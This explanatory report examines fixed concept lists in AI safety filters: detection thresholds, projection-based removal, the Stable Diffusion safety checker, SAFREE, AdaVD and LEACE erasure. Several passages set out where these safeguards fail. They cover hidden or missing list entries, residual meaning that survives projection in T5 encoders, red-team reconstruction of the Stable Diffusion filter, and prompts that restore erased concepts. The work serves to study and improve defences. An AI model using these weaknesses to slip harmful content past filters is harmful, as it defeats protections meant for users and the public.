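# How far a fixed list of concepts can remove or detect harmful content in AI models

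## What is a concept list, and how does a safeguard use one?

A concept list is a finite set of words, phrases, examples or category labels that a safeguard treats as harmful. A safeguard here is any component that developers add to an AI model to keep it from producing or passing on harmful content. Concept lists appear in image generators (which turn a written request, the prompt, into a picture), chatbots and other language models, detectors that moderate online content, and filters that clean training data.

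The lists differ a lot in size and purpose. The image service Midjourney blocks any prompt that contains certain words, according to *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024). The filter that comes with the image generator Stable Diffusion has a list of 17 concepts. *Keep It CALM* (Park, Lee and Shim, 2026) uses 210 harmful terms, 30 for each of seven categories, to study how far such a list reaches.

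Much of a list's appeal is that people can easily read it, argue about it and change it. But nobody has a complete list of harmful content, so a safeguard's effectiveness depends heavily on how it handles content that no entry names. Most safeguards that try to catch more than the exact wording of their entries use the model's own numerical encoding of words and images.

### Representations, directions and similarity

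An encoder is the part of a model that turns each text or picture it receives into a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers. This vector is the input's representation. For example, the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 condenses a whole phrase into 768 numbers. Engineers usually call an encoder's output an embedding and a value from inside the network an activation; "representation" covers both.

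Training ties these numbers to meaning. According to CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker*, the Stable Diffusion filter builds on CLIP, which has an image encoder and a text encoder trained to maximize the similarity between a picture's vector and the vector of its matching text. After training, phrases with related meanings tend to have similar vectors, and a program can compare a picture directly with a phrase.

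We can picture a vector as an arrow. A direction is an arrow of length one along which some property varies. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two arrows point the same way. To calculate it, we multiply the two vectors number by number, add up the products and divide by both lengths. It is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

Suppose an encoder represented each term with only two numbers, and gave "stabbing" the vector (3, 4), "knife attack" (4, 3), "surgery" (0, 5) and "picnic" (−4, 3). Each vector has length 5, so the cosine similarity of "stabbing" and "knife attack" is (3×4 + 4×3)/(5×5) = 0.96. For "stabbing" and "surgery" it is 0.8, and for "stabbing" and "picnic" it is 0. These numbers are made up, and no real encoder has axes this simple, but the high similarity between "stabbing" and "surgery" is realistic. Surgery, boxing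 and military history are examples of safety-adjacent benign content, which is allowed content that lies close in meaning to harmful content.

When "stabbing" is added to a concept list, its vector (3, 4) becomes an anchor concept, which is a list entry whose vector stands for the concept. A safeguard can use this vector in two different ways.

### Removal and detection

Detection compares content with the entries on the list and flags any match that scores above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, the toy list catches "knife attack" but not "surgery"; at 0.75 it catches both. Detection does not change the content itself. Once content is flagged, the safeguard can refuse the prompt, blank out the image, or pass the case to a human moderator.

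Removal changes the model's representation so that the model no longer expresses the concept. The simplest version subtracts from every vector the part that lies along the anchor. This leaves "picnic" unchanged but shortens "knife attack" from length 5 to 1.4 and "surgery" from 5 to 3. This version needs no threshold because it applies the same subtraction to every prompt, whether or not the prompt is harmful. The user still gets a picture, though it may differ from the one they asked for.

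*InGuard* (Alibaba AAIG, 2026), a paper on image generators, makes much the same distinction between "enhancement" methods, which suppress unsafe concepts, and "detection" methods, which identify risk. It points out two drawbacks of detection: a check on the finished image runs only after the generator has finished all its computation, and a filter that only flags prompts has to reject some that a small adjustment could have made safe. Removal avoids both problems, but its mistakes are harder to notice. If it strips out part of the meaning of a medical illustrator's prompt, the illustrator may just get a bad picture, whereas with a detector they would at least know that something had blocked the prompt.

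The same choice exists for language models. In *Keep CALM and Avoid Harmful Content*, Belo, Soares and Guimaraes (2025) chose removal over refusal. They wanted the model to answer a harmful prompt but leave out the harmful part. Before the model picks each token (a word or piece of a word), their method sets the harmful components of the last layer's output vector to zero.

Coverage and selectivity apply to both removal and detection, but coverage means something different for each. For removal, coverage is the share of a vector's squared length that lies inside the removed directions. In the example, it is 92% for "knife attack" and 64% for "surgery". For a detector, coverage is the share of harmful cases that it flags, so coverage figures for removal and detection can't be compared. Selectivity is the degree to which a safeguard leaves harmless content unchanged. The 64% for "surgery" is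 a failure of selectivity because surgery is harmless.

### What an entry can be

The simplest entry in a concept list is a string of letters. Matching strings takes almost no computation, and anyone can see why the filter blocked a prompt. But the filter checks only spelling, so one with the entry "murder" blocks "murder mystery dinner" and allows "a man lies dead, killed by his brother".

Embedding a phrase as a vector makes matching less dependent on exact spelling. Park and colleagues took the seven categories that are standard in research on image generators (harassment, hate, illegal activity, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content and violence) and had a language model suggest 30 terms for each, such as "bullying", "smuggling" and "forgery". They then embedded each term as a vector of 768 numbers. Latent Guard, a system by Liu and colleagues, also embeds its entries, and blocks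 a prompt when the prompt's similarity to any entry passes a threshold. But the vector for "forgery" encodes whatever training associated with the word, presumably including paper, signatures and courtrooms, and only some of that is harmful.

To isolate the harmful part of a term's meaning, Park and colleagues pair each harmful term with a harmless neighbour, such as "mockery" with "joke" and "insult" with "comment". They scale the two terms' vectors to length one and subtract the harmless vector from the harmful one. This mostly cancels what the terms share, leaving a difference that points from harmless to harmful. Averaging the differences over all the pairs in a category gives a single direction for that category.

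Belo and colleagues apply the idea to whole answers. They use 4,000 harmful prompts, each with one answer that complies and one that does not, plus ordinary conversations for comparison. They average the token vectors of each answer, then "whiten" the averages by shifting and rescaling them so that they centre on zero and vary equally and independently in every direction. Next they subtract the component that ordinary answers have in common and extract the few directions that account for most of what remains, separately for the complying and the non-complying answers. They label these directions, for example as violence, self-harm or refusal tone, only after extracting them, so the concept list here is the collection of examples.

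Both methods are called CALM, which stands for Concept Alignment and Latent Manipulation in Belo et al. and Counterfactual Adaptive Local Modulation in Park et al. The methods are unrelated and work on different kinds of model. To distinguish them, this report calls the first "the whitening method of Belo et al." and the second "the counterfactual method of Park et al."

An entry can also be a category label with a definition. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2023) defines inappropriate content as anything that, viewed directly, might be offensive, insulting or threatening, or might otherwise cause anxiety. This definition is much broader than any single phrase, but it is not a vector, so a person or another model has to read and apply it. When Park and colleagues tested their safeguard, they gave the generated images to a model that takes both pictures and text,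 and asked it whether each harm category was present, including by implication. If a label goes into an encoder without its definition, it becomes an embedded phrase like any other.

### The Stable Diffusion safety checker

Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator from 2022, has a safety checker, which is a detector whose list entries are embedded concepts. Hugging Face, the company that hosts the model, released the checker's code as *safety checker* (2023). The code is only 137 lines long and contains the whole procedure.

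After the generator finishes a picture, CLIP's image encoder turns it into a vector. The code computes the cosine similarity between that vector and each of 17 stored concept vectors. It then subtracts each concept's own threshold from the similarity and rounds the result to three decimal places. If any result is above zero, the code treats the image as unsafe. One version of the routine then sets every pixel to zero, so the user sees a black square.

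Three more vectors, under the heading "special care", make the filter stricter. If a picture matches one of them, the filter adds 0.01 to each of the 17 scores, which has the same effect as lowering all 17 thresholds by 0.01. The match alone does not flag the picture. For example, a picture with a similarity of 0.195 to a concept whose threshold is 0.200 normally passes, but it fails if it also matches a special-care vector. In a code comment, the programmers warn that increasing this adjustment makes the filter stronger but also blocks more benign images.

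The code does not show what the 17 concepts are. It reserves space for 17 vectors, which come with the model's weights as bare numbers. In *Add safety module functionality to readme*, natolambert, a contributor to the model's documentation, explains that the developers hid the concepts on purpose to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer, and that they set the threshold for each by hand. The same passage describes the comparison as one of class probabilities, but the code computes cosine similarities. In the discussion under natolambert's text, a user asked for at least broad hints about what the filter detects besides nudity. The model card from CompVis gives the filter's purpose only as identifying "NSFW" (not safe for work) images, and every field for test data, metrics and results still holds the placeholder "More information needed".

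Outside researchers had to reconstruct Stable Diffusion's safety filter to find out what its list leaves out. *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022) found that the filter is meant to block sexual content but ignores violence, gore and similarly disturbing material. Four years later, *InGuard* still describes the filter as one for sexual content and advises testing any detector of this type separately before relying on it for gore.

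The checker's list is short and narrow, but Schramowski and colleagues still declined to use the checker in their own experiments because of its high false-positive rate. They did think it suitable for warning users. How much harmless content a detector flags depends on where its vectors and thresholds sit, so even 17 vectors can flag a lot of it if they are badly placed.

### Three ways a list falls short

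A missing entry is a harm that occurs but isn't on the list, such as violence in the Stable Diffusion checker. Developers may have left it out by choice or oversight, or they may have had no way to include it. Liu and colleagues give the example of the name of a president who takes office after the list is finished. Developers can fix the gap by adding an entry, provided that somebody notices it.

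An incomplete entry is harder to spot. The concept is on the list, but its vector does not capture all the ways the concept appears, because the vector of a word shifts with the words around it. *Erasing Thousands of Concepts* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) puts the word for each concept into a variety of prompts, built from 2,582 templates, and models the distribution of the resulting vectors. A single anchor is only one point in that distribution. The toy example has the same defect. Removing "stabbing" left "knife attack" with 1.4 of its original length of 5, which may or may not be enough for a generator to draw the scene. A detector with this defect can miss a harmful picture because its similarity falls just short of the threshold. The entry needs more examples of the concept it already names, or a better vector, and adding new concepts to the list does not help.

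Some harms arise only from a combination of harmless concepts. A politician and a prison cell are each harmless subjects for a picture, but a realistic image of a particular politician in a cell may be a damaging fabrication. Putting "politician" or "prison cell" on the list would block many innocent pictures. Listing pairs is hardly practical either, since 1,000 harmless concepts form 499,500 pairs, nearly all of them innocent. A milder case comes from Alibaba AAIG, whose list of protected cartoon characters includes Doraemon, a blue robot cat. The phrase "a round blue robot animal without ears" suggests Doraemon, though it contains no word that anyone would list. Alibaba AAIG allows such lookalikes, but a stricter policy would treat the phrase as harmful.

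The boundaries between these gaps depend on how finely someone divides up the concepts. If a list has an entry for violence and a safeguard misses gore, one person might call the violence entry incomplete, while another might say the list lacks an entry for gore. Both would probably then add gore terms and see whether the misses stop. Outsiders cannot run that test when the list is hidden. A user who sees the Stable Diffusion checker pass a disturbing picture cannot directly tell whether the concept is absent from the list of 17, or present with a poor vector or too high a threshold.

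## What does removing listed directions take out, and what stays?

The "stabbing" example removed a single anchor. A real list has many anchors, and they overlap because related terms have similar vectors. To remove them together, a safeguard uses their span, which is the set of all vectors formed by scaling and adding the anchors. Two anchors that don't lie on the same line span a plane, and k anchors span at most k dimensions.

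### The projector and the residual

Put the anchors side by side as the columns of a matrix C. The projector, which is the matrix that keeps the part of a vector inside the span, is

P = C(CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ

where Cᵀ is C with its rows and columns swapped. The formula is easiest to read from the right. For a vector x, Cᵀx lists the dot products of x with each anchor (a dot product is the sum in the cosine formula, before the division by lengths). CᵀC holds the dot products of the anchors with one another, so multiplying by its inverse corrects for their overlap. This gives one weight per anchor, and C adds up the anchors with those weights. Removal subtracts the result and keeps the residual, (I − P)x, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is.

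The residual is at right angles to every anchor, because multiplying it by Cᵀ gives Cᵀx − CᵀC(CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀx = Cᵀx − Cᵀx = 0. If a vector is already at right angles to every anchor, Cᵀx is zero, so Px is also zero and the method leaves the vector unchanged, however harmful it is.

The coverage of a vector h is ‖Ph‖²/‖h‖², where the double bars mean length. Ph and the residual are at right angles, so their squared lengths add up to ‖h‖², and the residual's share is one minus the coverage. Park and colleagues use the same formula but often replace the full span with the k directions that account for most of the anchors' squared length.

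In a small example, the anchors are (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the harmful vector is h = (0.48, 0.36, 0.8), all of length 1. The anchors' dot products with h are 0.48 and 0.576. Their dot product with each other is 0.6, and correcting for it gives weights of 0.21 and 0.45. So Ph = 0.21 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.45 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (0.48, 0.36, 0). Coverage is 0.48² + 0.36² = 0.36, and the residual is (0, 0, 0.8), of length 0.8. Both anchors have a zero in third place, so no combination of them can produce the 0.8 in h.

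Adding up the squared cosines of h with the two anchors gives the wrong total, 0.48² + 0.576² = 0.56, because the anchors overlap and the sum counts part of h twice. Removing the anchors one after the other also fails because they overlap. Subtracting the part of h along (1, 0, 0) and then the part along (0.6, 0.8, 0) leaves (−0.17, 0.13, 0.8), which again has a component along (1, 0, 0).

Suppose the developers notice that h gets through and add a third anchor, (0, 0.6, 0.8), which has a cosine similarity of 0.86 to h. The three anchors now span the whole three-dimensional space, so P = I and removal turns every vector into zero, including harmless ones. Even a harmless vector at right angles to the new anchor, such as (0, −0.8, 0.6), disappears. Removing the span of the first two anchors leaves (0, 0, 0.8) of the new anchor and (0, 0, 0.6) of the harmless vector. These point in the same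 direction, so adding the new anchor removes the rest of the harmless vector. A real encoder has many more dimensions, but each linearly independent entry still removes one.

### How much would a random list cover?

A coverage figure means little without a baseline, because any subspace covers part of any vector by chance. If a vector of length 1 points in a random direction in d dimensions, the squares of its d coordinates add up to 1. By symmetry, each square is 1/d on average, so k of them add up to k/d on average. Only the relative orientation of the vector and the subspace matters, so a random k-dimensional subspace also covers k/d of a fixed vector's squared length on average. The mathematics paper *The hedgehog uniquely minimises every p-energy* (2026) proves that this share follows a beta distribution, and the dissertation *Approximate Consistency and Prediction Algorithms in Quantum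 Mechanics* gives its variance as k(d − k)/(d²(d/2 + 1)).

For the 768 numbers of the Stable Diffusion 1.4 text encoder, 34 random directions cover 4.4% on average, and 210 directions, one for each term on Park and colleagues' list, cover 27%. The standard deviations are about 1.0 and 2.3 percentage points, so luck makes little difference. Covering 90% would take about 691 random directions, which would also delete 90% of a typical harmless vector. (In three dimensions, two random directions cover 67% on average, so the two anchors in the worked example did worse than chance.)

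Anchors made from real words usually beat this baseline, partly because phrases like "stabbing" and "knife attack" are related, and partly because encoders don't spread vectors evenly through their space. In *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, Levi and Gilboa (2024) studied a CLIP model with 512 numbers per vector, using captions and pictures from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Some of the numbers varied far more than others, and many rose and fell together. The vectors therefore vary mostly along a limited set of directions, and any list of real phrases will cover some of them. A list of kitchen utensils would probably cover more of "stabbing" than the same number of random directions. This is why Park and colleagues compare unsafe lists with harmless lists of the same size as well as with random subspaces.

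### The mean that all embeddings share

Levi and Gilboa also found that the vectors don't centre on zero. For captions, the mean vector is 1.03 times as long as a caption vector's typical distance from it. The average squared length of a caption vector is the sum of the squares of these two lengths, so the mean, which is the same whatever a caption describes, accounts for about 51% of it (1.03²/(1.03² + 1)).

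This inflates coverage. As an idealised case, suppose that half of every word's squared length lies along the shared mean and the other half along a direction unique to that word, at right angles to all the others, so that the words share only the mean. One anchor then covers 25% of an unrelated word, nine anchors cover 45%, and n anchors cover n/(2n + 2), which approaches 50%. A list of 30 unrelated terms would cover 48% of both "stabbing" and "picnic". The 51% is only a rough guide for Stable Diffusion, whose text encoder is a larger CLIP model, and single terms may behave differently from captions. But any coverage figure for raw embeddings needs to be compared with the same figure for harmless words.

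The usual remedy is to subtract the mean before looking for harmful directions. Belo and colleagues do this as part of their whitening step. After deleting the harmful components, they reverse the whitening so that the model receives the kind of vector it normally works with. Park and colleagues subtract the mean when they compare categories, but not when they test projection, because the safeguards they study act on the raw vectors. Their measured coverage of unsafe categories therefore includes whatever the mean contributes.

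### A short residual can still be readable

Even 99% coverage leaves a residual with a tenth of the original length, since √0.01 = 0.1. Whether a classifier can read the concept from that residual depends on the noise, meaning how much vectors vary along the same direction for unrelated reasons.

A concept can be much easier to read from the residual at 99% coverage than at 36%, if the noise along the residual's direction is small enough. Suppose that coverage is 99% and that, along this direction, harmless prompts centre on 0 and harmful ones on 0.1, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02. A classifier with its threshold at 0.05 gets only 0.6% of cases wrong, because the threshold is 2.5 standard deviations from each centre. In the worked example, coverage was 36% and the residual had length 0.8. If the noise there also has a standard deviation of 0.8, the best threshold,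 0.4, is only half a standard deviation from each centre, and the classifier gets 31% of cases wrong.

Another reason length is a poor guide is that networks rescale vectors. A later layer can multiply a short residual by a large weight. Some procedures rescale the vector to length 1 after removal, as Park and colleagues do in their projection tests, and then only the residual's direction matters. Only experiments can show whether an image generator uses what is left. LEACE, an erasure method with a formal guarantee, addresses this problem by targeting what a linear classifier can detect rather than the residual's length.

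### SAFREE: projecting selected words of a prompt

*SAFREE* (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2024) applies the projector to the prompts of diffusion models without retraining the models. A diffusion model is an image generator that turns random noise into a picture over many denoising steps, guided at each step by the vectors of the prompt's tokens.

The user supplies a list of toxic terms, such as "Sexual Acts" and "Pornography" for nudity. SAFREE embeds each term, uses the vectors as the columns of C and computes P. It then decides which tokens to edit by leaving them out one at a time. For each token, it averages the vectors of the other tokens and measures the length of the average's residual. If leaving out "naked" makes the residual longer, the rest of the prompt lies farther from the toxic span, so "naked" was pulling the prompt towards it. SAFREE flags a token when leaving it out gives a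 residual more than 1% longer than the mean for the other tokens. The margin is presumably so small because leaving out one token barely changes the average.

SAFREE then replaces each flagged token vector p with Pᵢ(I − P)p and leaves the other tokens unchanged. Pᵢ projects onto the span of the leave-one-out averages, which is the same as the span of the prompt's own token vectors. Yoon and colleagues call this span the input space. This second projection is meant to keep the edited prompt close to something the generator can handle. When Yoon and colleagues blanked out the flagged tokens instead, the pictures for ordinary captions were slightly worse.

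The formula doesn't guarantee that the edited vector is both orthogonal to the toxic span and inside the input space, although Yoon and colleagues describe it as both. For example, if the toxic direction is (1, 0), the flagged token is (1, 1) and the input space is the line through the origin and (1, 1), removing the toxic part of the token gives (0, 1). Projecting that back onto the line gives (0.5, 0.5), which restores half of the toxic component. Nothing returns if the toxic directions lie entirely inside the input space or at right angles to it, but real prompts will usually fall between these two cases.

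SAFREE's last two parts adjust its strength. The first uses the edited prompt only for the denoising steps up to a cutoff, computed as 10 × sigmoid(1 − cos) and rounded. Here cos is the cosine similarity of the original and projected prompts, and the sigmoid is an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. The cutoff is 5 when projection leaves the prompt unchanged and 7 when the projected prompt is at right angles to the original, a narrow range for a setting meant to adapt to each prompt. The second part scales down some coarse features of the emerging image.

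Yoon and colleagues report that SAFREE reduced the rate of nudity from 17.8% with plain Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 3.4% on I2P, a set of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. The match between ordinary captions and their pictures barely changed. So removing a small span can work well when the list has entries for the concept and the encoder is CLIP.

Projection works less well with T5, a text encoder trained to fill in missing words, which several newer generators use. *CGCE* (Nguyen and Patel, 2025) tested SAFREE on the prompt "A woman naked posing for a photo shoot". SAFREE projected only the explicitly flagged tokens, and the generator still drew nudity, because T5 had mixed the meaning of "naked" into the vector for "woman". Forcing SAFREE to project every token produced only partial clothing. Better token selection would therefore not have been enough, since part of the meaning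 survived the projection.

Nguyen and Patel conclude that T5's space is too entangled and non-linear for any flat projection to work. They may be right, but one illustrated prompt isn't enough to show it. It could also be that a few toxic terms span too few directions to cover the way T5 encodes "naked" inside the word "woman". Adding anchors from such contexts would help to tell the two explanations apart, because if this removed the nudity and kept the woman, the original list was the problem.

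In tests on whole image generators, some of what looks like successful removal may come from elsewhere in the pipeline. On prompts designed to get past safeguards, Park and colleagues found that SAFREE cut unsafe images from 69.6% to 30.4% on SDXL, which has CLIP encoders, but only from 73.4% to 72.2% on FLUX.1, which uses T5. FLUX.1 also lacks negative prompting, a feature that steers a picture away from a second text. According to Nguyen and Patel, SAFREE's success on Stable Diffusion 3 relied heavily on that feature, and without it the projection did not fully erase the concept.

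### AdaVD: projecting inside the generator

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Precise, Fast, and Low-cost Concept Erasure in Value Space*, apply the projection inside the generator instead of to the prompt. Their method, AdaVD (Adaptive Value Decomposer), works in the cross-attention layers, which combine the text with the developing image. Each layer turns every token vector into a key and a value. Roughly, the key determines where in the picture the token has its effect, and the value determines what appears there. AdaVD edits only the values, so the layout can stay the same while the content changes.

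To erase "Van Gogh", AdaVD takes the vector of the last token, "Gogh", and copies it to every position after the opening marker. The last token is enough because CLIP's text encoder processes text from left to right, so that token's vector also carries information from "Van". The layer's weights then turn the copies into value vectors, which serve as anchors. For a single concept, AdaVD subtracts the part of each value vector in the prompt that lies along the anchor in the same position.

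For several concepts, the method uses the Gram–Schmidt procedure, which replaces overlapping anchors with directions at right angles to each other. The procedure scales the first anchor to length 1. It then takes each later anchor, subtracts the parts along the directions it already has, and scales the remainder to length 1. In the worked example, (1, 0, 0) stays as it is, while (0.6, 0.8, 0) becomes (0, 0.8, 0) after subtraction and (0, 1, 0) after scaling. The shortcut of adding squares now gives the correct result, 0.48² + 0.36² = 0.36. Wang and colleagues note that the formula with the matrix inverse gives the same result.

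Gram–Schmidt requires linearly independent anchors, meaning that none is a combination of the others. Wang and colleagues consider this reasonable because the concepts on a list should differ in meaning, but they also say that erasing "nudity" requires erasing synonyms and related terms such as "sexual". Near-synonyms are still linearly independent, so the procedure runs, but each one uses up as much of the space as an unrelated concept would. If two anchors have a cosine similarity of 0.95, only 31% of the second one's length remains after subtraction, and the procedure scales this remainder up to a full direction. That direction encodes the difference between the two synonyms, which may not be harmful. The later method in *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) also projects values and uses several directions per concept, but it keeps them at right angles to the concepts it is meant to preserve.

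Plain projection would also damage nearby concepts. Wang and colleagues give the cosine similarity of "Snoopy" and "Mickey" as 0.65, so erasing Snoopy would remove 0.65², or 42%, of the Mickey vector's squared length. To prevent this, they multiply the subtracted part by a shift factor, 2/(1 + exp(−100(cos − 0.93))), where cos is the similarity between the prompt's value and the anchor. The table shows the effect when AdaVD erases one concept.

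| Similarity to the anchor | Shift factor | Component along the anchor afterwards (original = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.96 | 1.91 | −0.91 |
| 1.00 | 2.00 | −1.00 |

So AdaVD is a strict projection only at a similarity of 0.93. Well below that it does almost nothing, and well above it subtracts the component about twice, which reverses it. With several concepts, each anchor has its own shift factor, which multiplies that anchor's weight (0.21 and 0.45 in the worked example). Wang and colleagues have in effect put a detector in front of the removal, and like other detectors it can miss harmful content. A harmful token with a similarity of 0.85 passes through almost unchanged.

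However, AdaVD affected related concepts much less than other methods did. When it erased "Snoopy", the score for how well pictures matched Snoopy prompts fell from 28.5 to 20.3. The AdaVD paper measured side effects with FID, a distance between two sets of pictures that is lower when the sets are more alike. Pictures of Mickey changed by 5.7, compared with 33.1 for the next-best method. After "Van Gogh" was erased, pictures in Picasso's style changed by 6.8 with AdaVD and by 130 with SAFREE. But FID counts any change, including changes that a user might not mind. In Yoon and colleagues' own test of SAFREE, a model shown pictures generated with Van Gogh removed still named the other artists correctly 85% of the time, compared with 95% for pictures from the unmodified generator.

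AdaVD can leave a concept in place when the list entry is too narrow. With "Van Gogh" on the list, it could not remove his style when the prompt also mentioned *The Starry Night*, because the title's tokens are so closely tied to him that they bring the style back. Wang and colleagues fixed this either by doubling the removal strength or by adding "Starry Night" as another entry. For nudity, AdaVD removed about 85% of the exposed body parts that a detector had found in the original pictures, although the detector made some mistakes.

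*HOSE* (2026) argues that broad concepts are harder to remove than characters because they have no fixed appearance and spread over several subspaces, so orthogonal projection cannot isolate them completely. It also points out that editing keys and values weakens the prompt's influence, but the generator's internal image features can still hold traces of the concept. Later steps can rebuild the concept from these traces, and no text anchor can prevent this.

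## What do linear erasure methods guarantee?

Research on erasing concepts grew out of work on gender bias and also began with a short word list. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) worked with word embeddings, which give every word one fixed vector learned from a large collection of text. They took ten gendered word pairs, such as "he" and "she", subtracted one vector in each pair from the other, and kept the single direction that accounted for most of the ten differences. They then removed this direction from every word that isn't gendered by definition, which changed the vector for "nurse" but not the one for "queen". Park et al.'s counterfactual method builds its harm directions in much the same way, from pairs like "mockery" and "joke".

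Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, agreed that the procedure removes the gender direction perfectly, but found that most of the gender information remained. They took the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words, judged by the original vectors, and used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort the corrected vectors into two groups without labels. The groups matched the words' original gender leaning 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before the correction. In a second test, they trained a classifier on 1,000 words and tested it on 4,000 others. The classifier, which can draw curved boundaries, got 88.9% right, compared with 98.3% before the correction. Guessing would get 50% in both tests.

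This happens because words keep most of their neighbours. After the correction, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Both tests used only words with strong gender associations, so the figures are probably lower for the rest of the vocabulary. Still, k-means with two groups always separates them with a flat boundary, so even a linear classifier could have done just as well, using information that the ten pairs missed.

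Other pairs would have given a somewhat different direction. According to *[Re] Badder Seeds* (2022), researchers almost always measure bias with lists of this kind, whose entries they call seed words. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) gathered seed lists from earlier studies and tested them on three collections of English text. They found that the seeds' own social biases and linguistic features can affect the measurements, and that researchers often reuse lists in contexts they weren't designed for.

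### From word pairs to labelled examples

Later methods replace the word pairs with labelled examples and let a classifier find the directions. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, deletes the directions it uses, and repeats with a new classifier until no linear classifier succeeds. The repetition addresses the problem that Gonen and Goldberg exposed, but it can remove many dimensions. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) used INLP to erase 18 parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from BERT, a language model whose vectors have 768 dimensions. Twenty rounds removed 360 of them, and a classifier still did better than always guessing the most common tag.

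Relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure (R-LACE) searches for the directions all at once. Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, write the underlying problem as a game:

min over θ, max over P, of Σₙ ℓ(yₙ, θᵀPxₙ)

Here xₙ is a representation, yₙ is its label, θ is the weights of a linear classifier, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction. P is a projection that deletes a fixed number of directions. Training alternates between adjusting θ to lower the total penalty and adjusting P to raise it. Finding P is difficult because the average of two projections is usually not a projection, so R-LACE relaxes the problem by allowing such averages during training.

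When Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies, R-LACE reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender close to chance with a small change to the vectors, while INLP did not. Their own method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), reduced accuracy to chance and ran about a hundred times faster, because it computes the erasure from a formula instead of searching for it.

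### The condition for linear guardedness

Linear guardedness is the state in which no linear classifier predicts a label from the representations better than a constant guess. To say when an eraser achieves it, let X be the representation and Z a label vector with one position per class, which holds a 1 for the example's own class and 0 elsewhere. Σ_XZ is the matrix of covariances between the numbers in X and the positions in Z. (The covariance of two quantities is positive if they tend to be above their averages together.) The eraser maps each x to Px + b. P now stands for the eraser's matrix, whereas in the earlier projection formula it kept the part to be removed. Belrose and colleagues prove that the erased representations are linearly guarded if and only if

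PΣ_XZ = 0

Column j of Σ_XZ equals pⱼ(μⱼ − μ), where pⱼ is the share of examples in class j, μⱼ is their mean vector and μ is the mean of all examples. The condition therefore requires P to map each difference μⱼ − μ to zero, so all classes have the same mean after erasure.

If every class has the same mean, no linear classifier can beat a constant guess under a convex loss, which is a penalty that curves upwards. A linear classifier's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector, plus a constant, so the average score of a class depends only on the class mean. Equal means therefore give every class the same average score. Because the loss is convex, the average loss within each class is at least as high as the loss at that average score. Giving every example the average score would do at least as well as the classifier.

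Equal means are also necessary. If the means differ, adding a very small weight along their difference to the best constant guess lowers the average cross-entropy, the convex loss that developers use to train most classifiers. The constant guess is therefore not the best linear classifier.

The same columns determine how many dimensions to delete. The overall mean is the weighted average of the class means, so the columns pⱼ(μⱼ − μ) add up to zero. Any one column is therefore minus the sum of the others, and the columns for k mutually exclusive classes span at most k − 1 dimensions. Two classes need only one direction, the difference between their means. To erase the 18 parts of speech, LEACE deletes 17 dimensions, while INLP deletes 360.

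Seven kinds of harm and a class for harmless content make eight classes, so erasure deletes at most seven dimensions. Without the harmless class, erasure makes the seven harms linearly indistinguishable from one another, but a classifier may still be able to tell all of them from harmless content. If a prompt can be both violent and hateful, the classes aren't exclusive, and each harm needs its own yes-or-no label. Erasing seven such labels also deletes at most seven dimensions.

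Many matrices satisfy the condition, because it determines which directions disappear but not where the remaining points land. LEACE uses the matrix that changes the vectors least, measured by average squared distance. It subtracts the mean, whitens the vectors (as the whitening method of Belo et al. does), finds the part of each vector that lies in the span of the whitened Σ_XZ, reverses the whitening on that part and subtracts it from the original vector. This transformation is generally not an orthogonal projection.

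### What "no better than a constant guess" means

The theorem's guarantee applies to convex losses, and accuracy is not one. Suppose that along some direction, all harmless prompts have the value 0, 90% of harmful prompts have the value 1, and the other 10% have −9. Both means are 0, so the representations are already linearly guarded and LEACE changes nothing. But flagging every value above 0.5 still catches 90% of the harmful prompts and no harmless ones. Real data are rarely this lopsided, but the Stable Diffusion safety checker works similarly, comparing a similarity score with a threshold set by hand.

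The guarantee also applies to all the examples pooled together, which can hide differences within subgroups. In the biography experiment by Belrose and colleagues, erasure lowered a classifier's accuracy at predicting people's professions only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between how often it recognised women and men who held a given profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 when they refitted the classifier on the erased vectors. This is compatible with the theorem, since men and women can have the same mean over all biographies and different means among nurses or surgeons. Similarly, a safeguard that erases violence across all prompts may leave it readable within news reports.

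In a deep network, erasing a concept at one layer is often not enough, because later layers are nonlinear and can make leftover information available to a linear classifier again. Belrose and colleagues therefore apply LEACE to every layer in order, fitting each eraser after the earlier ones have been applied. They tested this on parts of speech in LLaMA 7B, a language model from Meta. The model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while deleting random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69, so the erased directions clearly mattered to the model. Part of speech is a very broad property, though, and Belrose and colleagues say that much narrower concepts still need testing.

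### Seven erased harms and an eighth

Even a perfect eraser works only on the labels it is given. Suppose an encoder represents each prompt with eight numbers, and developers have labelled seven harms. Harmless prompts centre on 0 in all eight numbers. Prompts for the first harm centre on 1 in the first number and 0 in the others, prompts for the second harm centre on 1 in the second number and 0 in the others, and so on. Each number varies independently around its centre with a standard deviation of 0.1. The developers fit LEACE to equal numbers of examples from the harmless class and the seven harms.

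The class means differ only in the first seven numbers. LEACE sets each of these to its overall average, 1/8, and leaves the eighth number unchanged. This removes all information about the seven harms, so in this example no classifier of any kind can detect them.

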